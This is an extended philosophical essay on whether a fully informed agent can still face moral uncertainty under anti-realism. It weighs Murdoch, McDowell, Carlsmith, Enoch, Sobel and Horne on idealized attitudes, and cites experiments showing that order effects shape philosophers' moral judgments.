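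Andrew Sepielli builds his account on an attitude that Mark Schroeder calls "being for". To think that tax evasion is wrong is to be for blaming people for it. The strength of Mara's attitude represents how sure she is, and the amount of blame she favours represents how bad she thinks tax evasion is, so she can be strongly for mild blame or weakly for severe blame. Unlike Lenman's account, this allows a fully informed Mara to be unsure, because her attitude can be weak however much she knows.

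But MacAskill and colleagues raise several objections to it. Depression can weaken this attitude too. A utilitarian might be certain that murder is wrong and still oppose blaming murderers, because blame does more harm than good. Another objection concerns full certainty, which Sepielli explains by saying that everyone is fully for the combination "blaming or not blaming". It seems to follow that a person who is less than certain that promise-breaking is wrong prefers blaming-or-not-blaming to blaming, and it is hard to know what that preference would lead anyone to do.

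Julia Staffel also asks why these attitudes should obey the rules of probability at all. For ordinary beliefs, philosophers often answer this question by appealing to bets. Ridge notes that James Dreier doubts whether any betting behaviour could go with confidence in a fundamental value. Mara can bet on how many patients the hospice will treat, because somebody can count them, but nobody would know when to settle a bet that pain matters more than schooling.

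MacAskill and colleagues conclude that it is surprisingly difficult, though perhaps not impossible, for views of this kind to accommodate moral uncertainty. They also think it would be incredible to deny that such uncertainty exists. That seems right about actual people, but most of their examples concern people who still have something to find out. If an account like Sepielli's succeeded, Mara could know everything, know that no improvement would change her mind, and still be only 60 per cent sure that pain matters more. A defender of premise (3) could then admit that her doubt was real but deny that it gave her a reason to wait, since waiting would not reduce it.

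## Whether something can be revealed without a new fact

Waiting might still help Mara if she could come to see the facts she already has more clearly. People sometimes change what they value without learning a new fact, and they often say afterwards that they had been blind. If they are right, premise (3) leaves something out, because an agent who knew every fact might still have something in the world left to see.

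### Murdoch's mother-in-law

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Iris Murdoch's essay *The Idea of Perfection*, published by The Yale Review. A woman called M thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but vulgar, noisy and childish, and dislikes her accent and her clothes. M behaves beautifully and never lets this show. In time she tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch suggests imagining that D has emigrated or died, so that the change can only be in M.

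Murdoch argues against a view of moral choice that she finds in the philosopher Stuart Hampshire and many of their contemporaries. She compares it to shopping, where a customer inspects the goods as objectively as possible and then simply picks something. The fully informed agent in Carlsmith's argument is much like this customer. Murdoch thinks this view misses what M is doing, because M's moral effort goes into how she looks at D, and she has no choice to make. M is trying to see D "justly or lovingly" as well as accurately, and she will never finish, since she could always do it better.

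The example doesn't prove that anything was revealed to M. Murdoch admits that in real life it might be hard to tell, and that some people would say M was deluding herself, perhaps because she couldn't bear to think that her son had made a mistake. Murdoch stipulates that M was moved by love or justice, so the example shows what this kind of discovery would be like if it happened.

It also isn't clear that M learns no facts. She might remember that D was brusque only when nervous, and she certainly notices her own jealousy. To test premise (3), suppose instead that M already knows everything D ever said and why, knows that she herself is jealous, and still finds D vulgar. Is M missing anything?

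Murdoch would say that M is, but her answer relies on realism. Like G. E. Moore, she took goodness to be a real part of the world that people can know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, this moral reality is mostly other people, whom we fail to see because of our fantasies about them. Setiya (2013), in *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, reads her as a radical internalist about moral reasons. On this reading, someone who uses moral words competently but is unmoved by what they describe has only a shallow understanding of them. M would then lack knowledge of D, however many facts she had collected. But this gives an anti-realist who rejects this account of knowledge no reason to give up premise (3).

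An anti-realist can agree with Murdoch that D is a real person and that jealousy can make M wrong about her. But "juvenile" and "youthful" might describe the same behaviour, one with disapproval and the other with approval. R. M. Hare, a leading moral philosopher of Murdoch's time, thought that such words combine a description with an evaluation that the speaker adds. Hilary Putnam replied that the two parts are too entangled to separate, an idea he credited to Murdoch. Even if Putnam is right, it doesn't follow that the truth about D is independent of everyone's attitudes, because a word whose parts can't be separated can still depend on what its users care about.

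### McDowell on what stands out

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) draws on Murdoch and Aristotle and explains more exactly how people with the same facts could see a situation differently. Suppose two people are about to leave for a party when they hear that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. Both know the party would be fun. One of them weighs the party against the friend and reluctantly stays behind. For the other, the friend's trouble stands out as the fact that matters, and the fun of the party is no longer a reason to go. McDowell says that the virtuous person's competing reasons are silenced, whereas the reluctant person's are only outweighed.

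McDowell calls this sensitivity a kind of perceptual capacity and thinks it gives people knowledge. One objection is that both people perceive the same thing and merely want different things. McDowell replies that the extra desire can't just be concern for friends, because the reluctant person has that too. The difference comes from the virtuous person's whole conception of how to live. Nobody can write this conception down as a set of rules, and other people can understand it only by learning to see particular situations as the virtuous person does. So he thinks we can't treat it as a separate desire added to a neutral perception.

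McDowell denies that a hard moral case must either be settled by a general principle or left to a decision about what to say. A critic will pose this choice when arguments run out and people say things like "You simply aren't seeing it." The view that only a decision is left is a small version of the free-decision claim. McDowell responds with Wittgenstein's example of someone who is told to keep adding 2 and, after reaching 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008. This person's earlier answers were all correct, and they think they are going on in the same way. McDowell concludes that even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If so, moral judgement isn't reduced to a decision just because it also depends on such a sense.

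This is a good argument against assuming that a question has no answer just because no formula answers it. It is weaker support for realism. McDowell does describe ethical reality as part of our world, but he also says that the rationality of virtue can't be demonstrated from outside the practice. He leaves room to ask whether one moral outlook is objectively the right one. On the version of anti-realism most relevant to Mara, people have these perceptions only because of their emotional make-up, and so aren't perceiving an independent reality. McDowell suspects that this view rests on too much deference to science, but says he can't deal with it properly in the paper.

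A constructivist could therefore accept much of this. Someone might share a practice and still fail to see what it requires in a particular case. But what it requires there would be one of the attitude-dependent truths that a fully informed agent already knows, even if nobody could have taught it to her as a rule.

The experience of silencing can't show that someone has seen something, either. *Virtuous Construal*, which defends McDowell's account, suggests that silencing may not be exclusive to virtuous people. A gambler on a winning streak may stop feeling that the rent is a reason to go home. If the school no longer seemed to matter to Mara, she could not tell from this alone whether she had noticed something or lost sight of something.

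### Attunement

Carlsmith's 2024 essay *On attunement* describes what it is like to have experiences of this sort. He uses "attunement" to mean, roughly, "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". A person's own concerns recede, and something outside the person, often something familiar, comes to seem new and important.

One of his examples is the novelist Zadie Smith, who for much of her life hated Joni Mitchell's music, which sounded to her like wailing. One day her husband was playing it in the car on the way to Tintern Abbey, a ruined church, and she hated it as usual. Then, as she wandered around the ruin in the sunshine, she found herself humming. The songs now make her cry uncontrollably, with a feeling she thinks is closer to joy than to happiness. She asks how anyone can hate something so completely and then suddenly love it.

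Carlsmith says attunement often feels more like a realization than a change of belief, because the facts are the same as before. He doubts that "learn the facts" describes well how people come to see what matters this way. He also doubts that attunement is just a strong desire. Hunger, fear and pride can be more intense, but he doesn't trust them nearly as much when deciding how to live. Experiences of attunement pull him towards realism, because they seem to show him something valuable outside himself.

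But he concedes that an anti-realist may be able to explain all this. Perhaps he simply trusts some experiences of caring more than others, and those experiences affect him more deeply and for longer. Attunement would then be a fact about what he cares about and which of his cares he wants to guide him, though he thinks it would still be a very important one.

One problem with using attunement as evidence is that the word already implies approval. Underpasses may look different and full of meaning to a man who was once mugged in one, but nobody would call this attunement. Smith's case is also awkward for realists, since people who dislike Joni Mitchell don't seem to be making a mistake. Kirwin argues that realism is compatible with legitimate differences of this kind between people. Perhaps Smith discovered one good thing among many, and other people are free to ignore it, but in her case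 it seems simpler to say that her taste changed.

### The anti-realist reply

An anti-realist can agree that these experiences happen and matter. The best reply is to ask whether the person came to know something. If so, a fully informed agent would have known it already. If not, the person has a new attitude to the old facts, and nothing was revealed.

Many of these changes do involve information. Smith found out what it is like to love those songs, much as Jackson's scientist finds out what it is like to see red. Smith also found out that she could love them. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith imagines someone eating pork chops who hears about a man who keeps his dog in a metal crate too small for it to roll over. The diner is horrified, then remembers that farms treat pigs in much the same way. If the horror spreads to the pigs, the diner may feel that something has broken open. Carlsmith says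 the diner has learned what their heart responds to. The diner can learn this while thinking about pigs, just as someone trying a mango for the first time can learn about their own tastes while thinking about the mango.

Now suppose M has all of this information in advance. She knows how she would see D after a year of honest reflection, and even what it would feel like to see D that way. The year goes as she expected, and the only new thing is that she now feels it. The anti-realist says that this is a change of attitude, and can explain why it seems like a discovery. People judge their old attitudes by their new ones, so they think they had failed to see something before. Some people describe joining or leaving a religion in these terms.

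There may be a third possibility, which is probably the best answer available to Murdoch's side. Someone can check every step of a proof and only later see why it works, or look at a drawing of a duck for some time before seeing that it is also a drawing of a rabbit. They haven't found a new step or a new line, but it would be odd to say that only their attitude has changed. Perhaps M comes to understand D in this way.

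But in those cases we can check whether the person has understood. Someone who sees why the proof works can adapt it to a similar theorem, and someone who sees the rabbit can point to its ears. If M can now predict how D would treat a frightened child, she has understood something about D, and full information should have included it. If she can't do anything like this and has only come to like what used to annoy her, the comparison with the proof doesn't show that she has understood anything new. So the anti-realist reply seems to succeed.

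Mara could still have a reason to wait if she trusts decisions she makes after a month with dying patients more than earlier ones. But her reason wouldn't be that she might get the answer wrong by deciding now.

### The novel and the bliss machine

The reply is harder to accept when most people would not want the change. One of two examples in Carlsmith's 2021 essay is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist who learned that it would do this to her could regard it as brainwashing or as a more compelling vision of life than her own, but if she read it, she would take the second view.

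The other example is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard doing so as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals are the same kind as those produced by travel, good food or falling in love. Even someone who now cares more about other things than about pleasure would change their mind. The question is whether they have become addicted or have learned how good bliss is.

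Only users of the machine know what its bliss is like. If learning about an experience is enough to make a change of values an insight, then the users have had an insight, and everyone else is in the position M was in before she looked again. Perhaps the users instead learned what bliss is like and also acquired a new attitude, prizing it above everything else. But M's new warmth towards D is a new attitude too. In either case, the anti-realist reply gives no reason to treat M and the users differently. Their feelings don't distinguish them either, because a user might sincerely report a calm and joyful sense of having finally seen what matters.

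Most people would probably say that M has improved and that the machine has damaged its users. A realist can at least say that M may have moved closer to the truth about value and the users further from it. Carlsmith admits in the 2023 essay that anti-realists find it harder to explain the blindness of someone who turns away from what happens in a factory farm, though he expects they can often give some account of it.

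One criterion he considers is that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If a fiery orator could have convinced Mara of anything, his convincing her to build the school counts for very little. The criterion also helps in M's case. If she would have ended up delighted with any daughter-in-law, because she needed to believe that her son had chosen well, she wasn't really looking at D.

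But the test fails as a general one. Mara would have become attached to a different home town if she had grown up there, but nobody thinks she was manipulated into being fond of the actual one. Some manipulation also works only because of its content. The egoist novel may move its readers only because of exactly what it says, and a similar book in praise of honesty would then leave them unmoved. The bliss machine is hard to classify. Its designers could perhaps make people prize some other activity by attaching the same bliss to it, but a good cook can also make people fond of all sorts of food, and that doesn't seem like manipulation.

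The usual reason for the criterion is that a method capable of convincing people of anything is a poor guide to the truth. An anti-realist also can't use this reason, because on that view there is no independent truth about value that Mara's values could fail to track.

### Insight by whose standards?

An anti-realist can make some distinctions without relying on anyone's attitudes. If M disliked D partly because she wrongly believed that D had married for money, correcting that belief is different from giving M a drug that makes her like everybody. But the novel contains no falsehoods, and a fully informed agent has no false beliefs to correct.

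Whether a change came about through reasoning is also a fact. But Smith didn't reason her way to loving Joni Mitchell, so a rule against changes that bypass reasoning would count her change as damage, along with the bliss machine's effects. The rule would also need a defence, since how a change happens doesn't by itself show that it was an insight. Asking people afterwards doesn't separate insight from damage either, because the machine's user will endorse its effects just as the egoist will endorse the novel's.

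The attitudes people had beforehand distinguish these cases much better. M already wanted to be fair, suspected that she was jealous, and chose to look again. The altruist would have hated to become an egoist. So by their own earlier standards, M has improved and the novel has damaged the altruist. Smith is a harder case because she had no wish to like Joni Mitchell, but she presumably cared about music and would have been glad to enjoy more of it. Carlsmith's concession about attunement fits this approach, since he appeals to the experiences he already trusts.

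The trouble is that the same change can then be an insight for one person and damage for another. Someone who already despises pity can call the change produced by the egoist novel an insight. If M had been proud of her snobbery and a friend had tricked her into seeing D kindly, then by her earlier standards the friend would have damaged her.

An expressivist can reject that verdict, because Mara can approve of M's change and so call it an insight, whatever M's standards were. But the egoist can call the novel's effect an insight in the same way. So an anti-realist can identify some mistakes without appealing to attitudes, but must appeal to them to sort all of these changes into insight and damage.

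If full information includes knowing what every relevant experience is like, Mara may have to spend time in the bliss machine to become fully informed. She could reasonably refuse, because she would expect to come out caring less about both the hospice and the school. But if she did go in, she might no longer be torn between them afterward, because she would want to spend the money on more time in the machine.

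## Why anti-realists idealize, and whether ideal selves would agree

If Mara can reasonably refuse to enter the bliss machine, even though her information would be incomplete without it, why should a fully informed Mara matter to an anti-realist, and why don't subjectivists go by what she favours now? Some philosophers who have appealed to better-informed attitudes were not anti-realists.

### From Sidgwick to Smith

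Sobel reports that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a definition of a person's good in terms of desire should refer to what the person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. But Sidgwick was a realist. He believed that reason can grasp truths about what people ought to do, and that these truths don't depend on anyone's desires.

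Roderick Firth applied a similar idea to right and wrong in 1952. Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that, on theories like Firth's, an act is right because an ideal observer, who is usually omniscient, would approve of it. Firth called the view a form of absolutism because it holds everybody's moral judgements to the same standard. It still makes rightness depend on the attitudes somebody would have, so it is anti-realist in the sense that matters for Mara. Richard Brandt began with a theory of this kind and later turned to the desires people would have after vivid exposure to the facts.

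Three more recent philosophers are harder to classify. David Lewis tied value to what people would be disposed to value if they imagined it fully and accurately, and Street counts him as an anti-realist. Peter Railton calls himself a realist, because what a fully informed Mara would want the actual Mara to want is a natural fact that holds regardless of what anyone believes about it. Michael Smith also claims to be a realist. He thinks people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do, and that all fully rational people would want the same things.

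Railton and Smith call themselves realists, and they are right by the looser standard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which doesn't require independence from attitudes. But both explain value or reasons by what idealized people would want. If nothing independent of those wants makes the wants correct, both views are anti-realist in the narrower sense of denying mind-independent values.

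### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that most of these philosophers have no good reason to prefer ideal attitudes to actual ones. Someone who relies on a watch has reason to clean it and charge its battery, because a watch in good condition is more likely to show the right time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a neglected watch would be as accurate as a clean one, and its owner would have no such reason to look after it.

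A realist can idealize Mara because, if the hospice really is better, she is more likely to see this when she is calm and well informed, just as a well-maintained watch is more likely to show the right time. An idealizing subjectivist thinks that her ideal attitudes make the hospice better. On this view, there is no independent answer for idealization to help her find, so it is unclear what makes one condition ideal and another merely different.

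Enoch considers other reasons for idealizing. One is that it gives more plausible results, since it implies that someone who mistakes petrol for gin should not drink it. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that philosophers could construct many theories with the right results, and that a theory needs something else in its favour. Another reason is that idealizing matches what people do when they are unsure, such as imagining an option more vividly. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find.

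The subjectivist can agree that ordinary thinking contains this mistake and offer a revised account of value that keeps the useful parts. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute such an account. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, many prominent idealizers, including Lewis, Railton and Brandt, presented their views as revisions of this kind. But the subjectivist still has to say which parts of our practice are worth keeping.

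### Information about the options

Sobel answers that information does help people track independent truths, but these are not truths about value. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers might have the taster cleanse the palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win or assuming that one ought to. They only need to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour.

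Sobel thinks full information should do the same for other choices. If Mara wants the hospice because she falsely imagines it as a cheerful place where nobody suffers, then in a sense she wants something else that she has mistaken for the hospice. A desire she would keep after picturing the hospice accurately is more truly a desire for the hospice, so a subjectivist who cares about what people want has a reason to prefer that desire.

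Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because they want a person's good to have a real connection with that person. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very odd to avoid asking for fear of forming alien desires. Actual desires can be more alien than informed ones. Harriet, for example, already disowns her wish for her colleague to suffer, and Enoch's starting point would give that wish authority too. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

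Sobel's answer seems right, but it justifies less than most idealizers want. It gives Mara a reason to learn what the hospice and the school would be like, but not to consult a version of herself who is calmer, more coherent or more empathetic, unless those traits also improve her picture of the options. Harriet may know exactly what her colleague's suffering would be like and still want it. And if an accurate table and an accurate film leave Mara with different desires, both desires are for the hospice as it really is.

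Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both gone wrong by overlooking the different roles idealization can play. He thinks subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. Idealization can correct an attitude or extend one. Mara may never have thought about a travelling hospice that treats people at home, so she has no attitude to it that anyone could correct. But we can still apply her existing outlook by asking what she would think of it. A subjectivist probably needs idealization that extends attitudes, since otherwise nothing Mara has failed to consider could be valuable relative to her.

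### Doing without ideal selves

Some subjectivists reject even that. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, gives authority only to what people actually want for its own sake. The person who would love pineapple already wants pleasant tastes and doesn't know that pineapple would provide one. On this view, information matters only because it shows people how to get what they already want, and nobody has to ask what an imaginary person would want. The travelling hospice can be valuable to Mara because she already wants less pain in the town.

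Enoch also asks Hubin why only some desires should count. The subjectivist can answer more easily here, because a person who wants the glass of petrol only as a means to drinking gin does not also want it for its own sake. Ignoring the desire for petrol therefore loses nothing the person cares about.

Some think that cases of oppression show that subjectivists must idealize. A woman whose family has never let her study may no longer want to, and it seems wrong to conclude that studying would do her no good. But Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace attitudes like hers by appealing to ideal conditions. He thinks subjectivism can explain, without ideal conditions, why her good goes beyond satisfying these adapted attitudes. For example, she may still want to be respected or to understand things, and studying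 could help with both.

This approach is attractive because it avoids galaxy Joe, but it doesn't resolve Mara's conflict. She wants dying people to suffer less and children to learn, each for its own sake, and knowing how to achieve either doesn't settle how to weigh them. Carlsmith ends up fairly close to this position. His preferred version of idealizing subjectivism mostly reduces to the modest observations that people can be wrong about how to get what they value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to various processes and imaginary advisers.

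### Whether having nothing left to learn is a reason

Carlsmith's argument suggests another reply to Enoch. Perhaps subjectivists should choose the fully informed Mara because she is the only version of her with nothing left to learn. Any less informed version would have to admit that some further fact might change her mind.

That explains why an idealization based on information should stop at full information, but not why subjectivists should base it on information. If no truth about value exists for Mara to miss, Enoch can ask why it matters that she is missing other truths. Sobel has the best answer, which is that Mara cares about the actual people in the town, so she wants her attitudes to respond to what would actually happen to them. And according to the nothing-to-learn claim, once she knows everything, nobody can tell her to wait for a more accurate picture.

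How well these two reasons work depends on the kind of information:

- **Empirical and logical facts.** Both reasons apply. If Mara has the wrong number of patients, or hasn't noticed that her money will run out, she is choosing between projects that don't exist.
- **What experiences are like.** Knowing what it is like to die in pain makes her picture of the hospice more accurate. But having an experience can also change what she cares about, as the bliss machine does, and neither reason supports that part of the effect.
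- **Her own attitudes.** If Mara favours the school mainly to please her old teacher, her picture of the school may be perfectly accurate. The nothing-to-learn claim still applies, because there is something relevant that she doesn't know. But it doesn't imply that she should discard a desire when she learns where it came from.
- **Her own eventual choice.** Neither reason helps, because knowing what she will choose gives her no better idea of either project.

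So the argument gives anti-realists a reasonable case for ideal selves with more information, and no case for any other improvement. Even the case for information is weak for someone who would rather not know. A widower might wrongly believe that his wife was always faithful, have no interest in finding out, and gladly take a pill that prevented him from ever doubting it. His fully informed self would know about her affairs, and so couldn't share the comfort he values.

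Railton's adviser model helps here, because the widower's ideal self could know about the affairs and still want him to take the pill. But that ideal self has had to live with the truth, and may no longer give comfort as much weight as the widower does. If the widower objects to being represented by such a person, telling him that he would have nothing left to learn won't persuade him, since he never wanted to learn about the affairs.

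### Which idealization?

Even if subjectivists can justify idealizing Mara, they still have to say which procedure to use. Carlsmith considers three answers: some procedure is privileged whatever Mara thinks of it, her actual attitudes determine the procedure, or her idealized attitudes do.

Even full information, Carlsmith's best candidate for the first answer, will probably leave Mara torn, so a subjectivist needs another way to settle the conflict. One popular suggestion is reflective equilibrium, but she could make her principles and judgements fit together in many ways. If a simple principle conflicts with a strong intuition about one patient, she can give up either. Scientists who prefer simple theories can point out that such theories have often turned out to be true. Carlsmith asks why Mara should favor simple principles if there is no independent truth about values for simplicity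 to indicate.

More elaborate procedures have the same problem. Some writers imagine many copies of a person debating, betting and voting until they reach a conclusion. Someone has to decide the voting rules, who sets the agenda, and how much to protect a minority of the copies. The usual assumption that the copies would use the best rules relies on a value judgement about which rules are best. Choosing a calm Mara over an angry one also requires a value judgement, because anger distorts some people's thinking but makes others notice an injustice they had learned to ignore. An anti-realist who simply declares calm to be ideal assumes a value while claiming to describe where values come from.

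Mara's own preferences about how to reflect could determine which idealization to use, provided they don't conflict. She may trust herself more after a good night's sleep and wish that she were more patient. Her ideal self could then be the person she would become by following those preferences. But her preferences about how to reflect can conflict just as much as her preferences about hospices and schools. If she is torn between trusting her feelings and trusting her principles, she has no favoured procedure for resolving the conflict.

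Even if Harriet's preferences about reflection were clear, it isn't obvious why they should override her other preferences. She wants her colleague to suffer, and she also wants not to want this. Idealizers usually give priority to the second desire, but the fact that it is about the first doesn't show that it should have more authority.

This approach also makes Mara infallible about how to reflect. Suppose she endorses a method and then discovers that it would lead her to stop caring about her brother. She would surely count this against the method. But if her endorsement makes the method authoritative, her concern for her brother gives her no reason to doubt it. The widower would be infallible too. The procedure he favours starts with the pill, so his ideal self would be permanently deceived, and whatever that self wanted would be valuable relative to him.

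Someone might reply that the widower would choose differently if he were better informed. This leads to the third answer, that the right idealization depends on the agent's idealized attitudes, which is circular. To find out which procedure is right for Mara, we ask which one she would choose if idealized, but we already need the procedure to know what "idealized" means here.

Some procedures would at least be recommended by anyone who went through them. But this test is very easy to pass, since a cult that brainwashed Mara into collecting paperclips could also make her recommend the brainwashing.

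A mixture of actual and idealized attitudes avoids the circle, but the idealization still has to stop somewhere. Suppose ten copies of Mara think for a thousand years, and another ten check every step of their reasoning. Why not a hundred copies, or a million years, or a second team to check the first? In ordinary life people stop because time is short. An idealizing subjectivist can't give that reason, because the procedure is imaginary and can be as long as anyone likes. The subjectivist also can't defend the procedure as merely good enough, since its result is supposed to make things valuable.

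### When the order matters

Even a fully specified procedure may have more than one possible result. A process is path-dependent if its endpoint depends on the order of its steps. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. The person moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes new friends, who shape the person's values. If the person had met someone else first, much of this would have gone differently.

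Suppose we represent how much Mara cares about the dying, compared with schooling, by a number between 0 and 1. Above 0.5 she favours the hospice, and below 0.5 the school. She starts at 0.5 and will read two memoirs, one by a hospice nurse and one by a teacher. The first one she reads moves her 0.2 towards its author's side, but the second moves her only 0.1 towards its author's, because the first has already affected what she notices and whom she sympathizes with.

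If she reads the nurse first, she ends at 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 and builds the hospice. If she reads the teacher first, she ends at 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 and builds the school. She reads the same two books either way, and neither contains anything false. She could learn about the effect of the order and average the two results, but that would return her to 0.5.

If the books affected only Mara's beliefs about the town, and she updated them by the standard rule of probability, the order would make no difference, because the probability of a claim given A and B is the same as its probability given B and A. Path dependence arises when reading one book changes how she responds to the next. This often happens when people form values, and an idealizing subjectivist can't dismiss one of the orders as less accurate.

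### Experiments on philosophers

Few people come closer than professional philosophers to reflecting on morality for a living, but the order in which they consider cases still affects their judgments. In a study that Schwitzgebel described in the blog post *instability of philosophers judgments* (2011), he and Fiery Cushman had professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics judge pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders. They reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that order affected all three groups to a similar degree. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, earlier experiments had nearly all used people without philosophical training, so defenders of philosophers' intuitions could say that the results didn't apply to experts.

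Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a man into the boxcar's path. Many philosophers explain why Push seems worse by appealing to the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed this doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first.

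Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to make the effect go away. In their 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees answered an online questionnaire. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or a variant in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. The two cases appeared in random order, and the scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

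Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Participants gave the two cases the same rating 24 per cent of the time when they saw Switch first and 45 per cent of the time when they saw it second. Philosophers showed no detectable advantage in resisting the order effect. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two cases in a pair equally rose from 26 to 56 per cent, a larger shift than among the other philosophers, but this comparison rests on only 99 people and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

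Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others, but the order effects weren't detectably smaller.

The study also tested whether wording affected people's choices. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800, so both save 200 on average. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the question gave the number who would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when the question gave the number who would die. For the other participants, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

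These results are embarrassing for philosophers, but they provide little evidence about ideal conditions. Ninety-eight seconds of thought is far short of a thousand years, and nobody in the study had full information. A fully informed Mara would know about order effects and could go through the cases in every order. The effects may also be superficial. In 2015, unlike in 2012, the order of the trolley cases had no detectable effect on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59 against 62 per cent).

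People who saw Push first were more likely to judge Switch the same way. This matters for ideal selves because reflection that aims only at consistency could preserve such an order effect instead of removing it. Mara can make her judgements consistent by fitting the others to whichever one she formed first.

### Too many ideal selves

In 2022 Horne argued that idealizing leaves subjectivists with too many ideal selves. Information rules some options out, as when someone who dreams of being a famous athlete learns how tedious the training is. But it also adds options, such as a fruit that someone has never heard of and would love. A fully informed person would discover a huge number of such options, including whole ways of life.

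Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist or an investor in green technology. She might also do so as an eco-terrorist with devoted comrades and a strong sense of purpose. A realist can exclude the last life because killing people is wrong, but a subjectivist can exclude it only if something in Greenie's attitudes does.

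Perhaps a single ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives, in which case she finds them equally good and can't advise the actual Greenie which to choose. Or perhaps nobody could appreciate them all, and there are several ideal Greenies. The ideal conservationist is horrified by the ideal eco-terrorist, who despises her for achieving so little, and there is no further ideal self to settle their disagreement.

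Horne's solution is to give the decision back to the actual Greenie. Greenie can only really occupy her actual point of view, so she should assess her ideal selves from there, and deciding what to do becomes partly deciding who to be. Horne considers whether Greenie should let the ideal selves vote, or treat them as trustees who act on her behalf, and concludes that Greenie is completely free to choose which of them has authority.

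One objection is that people consult ideal selves because they don't fully trust their present judgement, so letting Greenie's present judgement decide which ideal self to trust seems to restore the authority that idealizing was supposed to take away. This objection is too strong, because a patient who knows little medicine can still choose a doctor sensibly, and Greenie can learn a lot from her ideal selves before choosing among them. The solution is less helpful to Mara, whose present attitudes are evenly divided between an ideal self who builds the hospice and another who builds the school. She can choose one, but nothing in her attitudes guides the choice.

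Giving the actual person the last word does deal with a problem raised by Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music is good for him for its own sake. On Railton's theory, this is because a fully informed David would want the actual David to want it. Zhuang asks how anyone could explain that fact about the fully informed David, and finds trouble with every answer:

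- If observers can't work out what he would want from the descriptive facts, his good seems to rest on a personal desire that the theory hasn't explained, and the account may be circular.
- If they work it out from his present love of music, his good depends on his state of mind and is not independent in the way a realist wants.
- If they work it out from a love of music that only his ideal self has, it is unclear why this should matter to the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears music.

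This objection has some force against Railton's realism, but an idealizing subjectivist can accept the second answer, because on that view David's good is supposed to depend on his attitudes. The first answer also seems less damaging than Zhuang suggests, since David's psychology might determine what he would want even if no observer could predict it. Prediction may be possible anyway, since, as Kawall points out in writing about ideal observers, people can predict how a bat will react without being able to navigate by echo themselves. The third answer is a problem for everyone who idealizes, and it gets worse the more the ideal self differs from the actual one.

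Kawall also considers the worry that an ideal observer's view of a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, and sensibly replies that there is no reason to think so. But the order in which someone reads two books is a much more plausible influence. If David's ideal selves disagree because of it, better methods of prediction will reveal the disagreement but not which self he should believe.

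### Convergence and partial consensus

An idealizer can hope that these differences eventually disappear. Perhaps Mara would reach the same conclusion whichever memoir she read first, once she had read ten thousand more. In the numerical example, each later book might move her less than the one before, which would preserve her early lean, or the later books might outweigh the first two. Full information alone doesn't determine which would happen.

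Agreement among different people is even harder to count on. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people in the future would come to agree on what is good and be motivated to pursue it. They are especially doubtful if anti-realism is true, because people would start from different attitudes and could reflect in different ways, with no independent truth to bring them together. They see more hope in bargaining between people whose values still differ. Michael Smith's claim that fully rational people would agree rests on an assumption about what rationality requires, and a perfectly coherent Caligula seems to be a counterexample.

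Convergence among ideal selves also isn't always reassuring. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All his ideal selves would then agree. A realist could still call them wrong, but it is hard to see how an idealizing subjectivist could.

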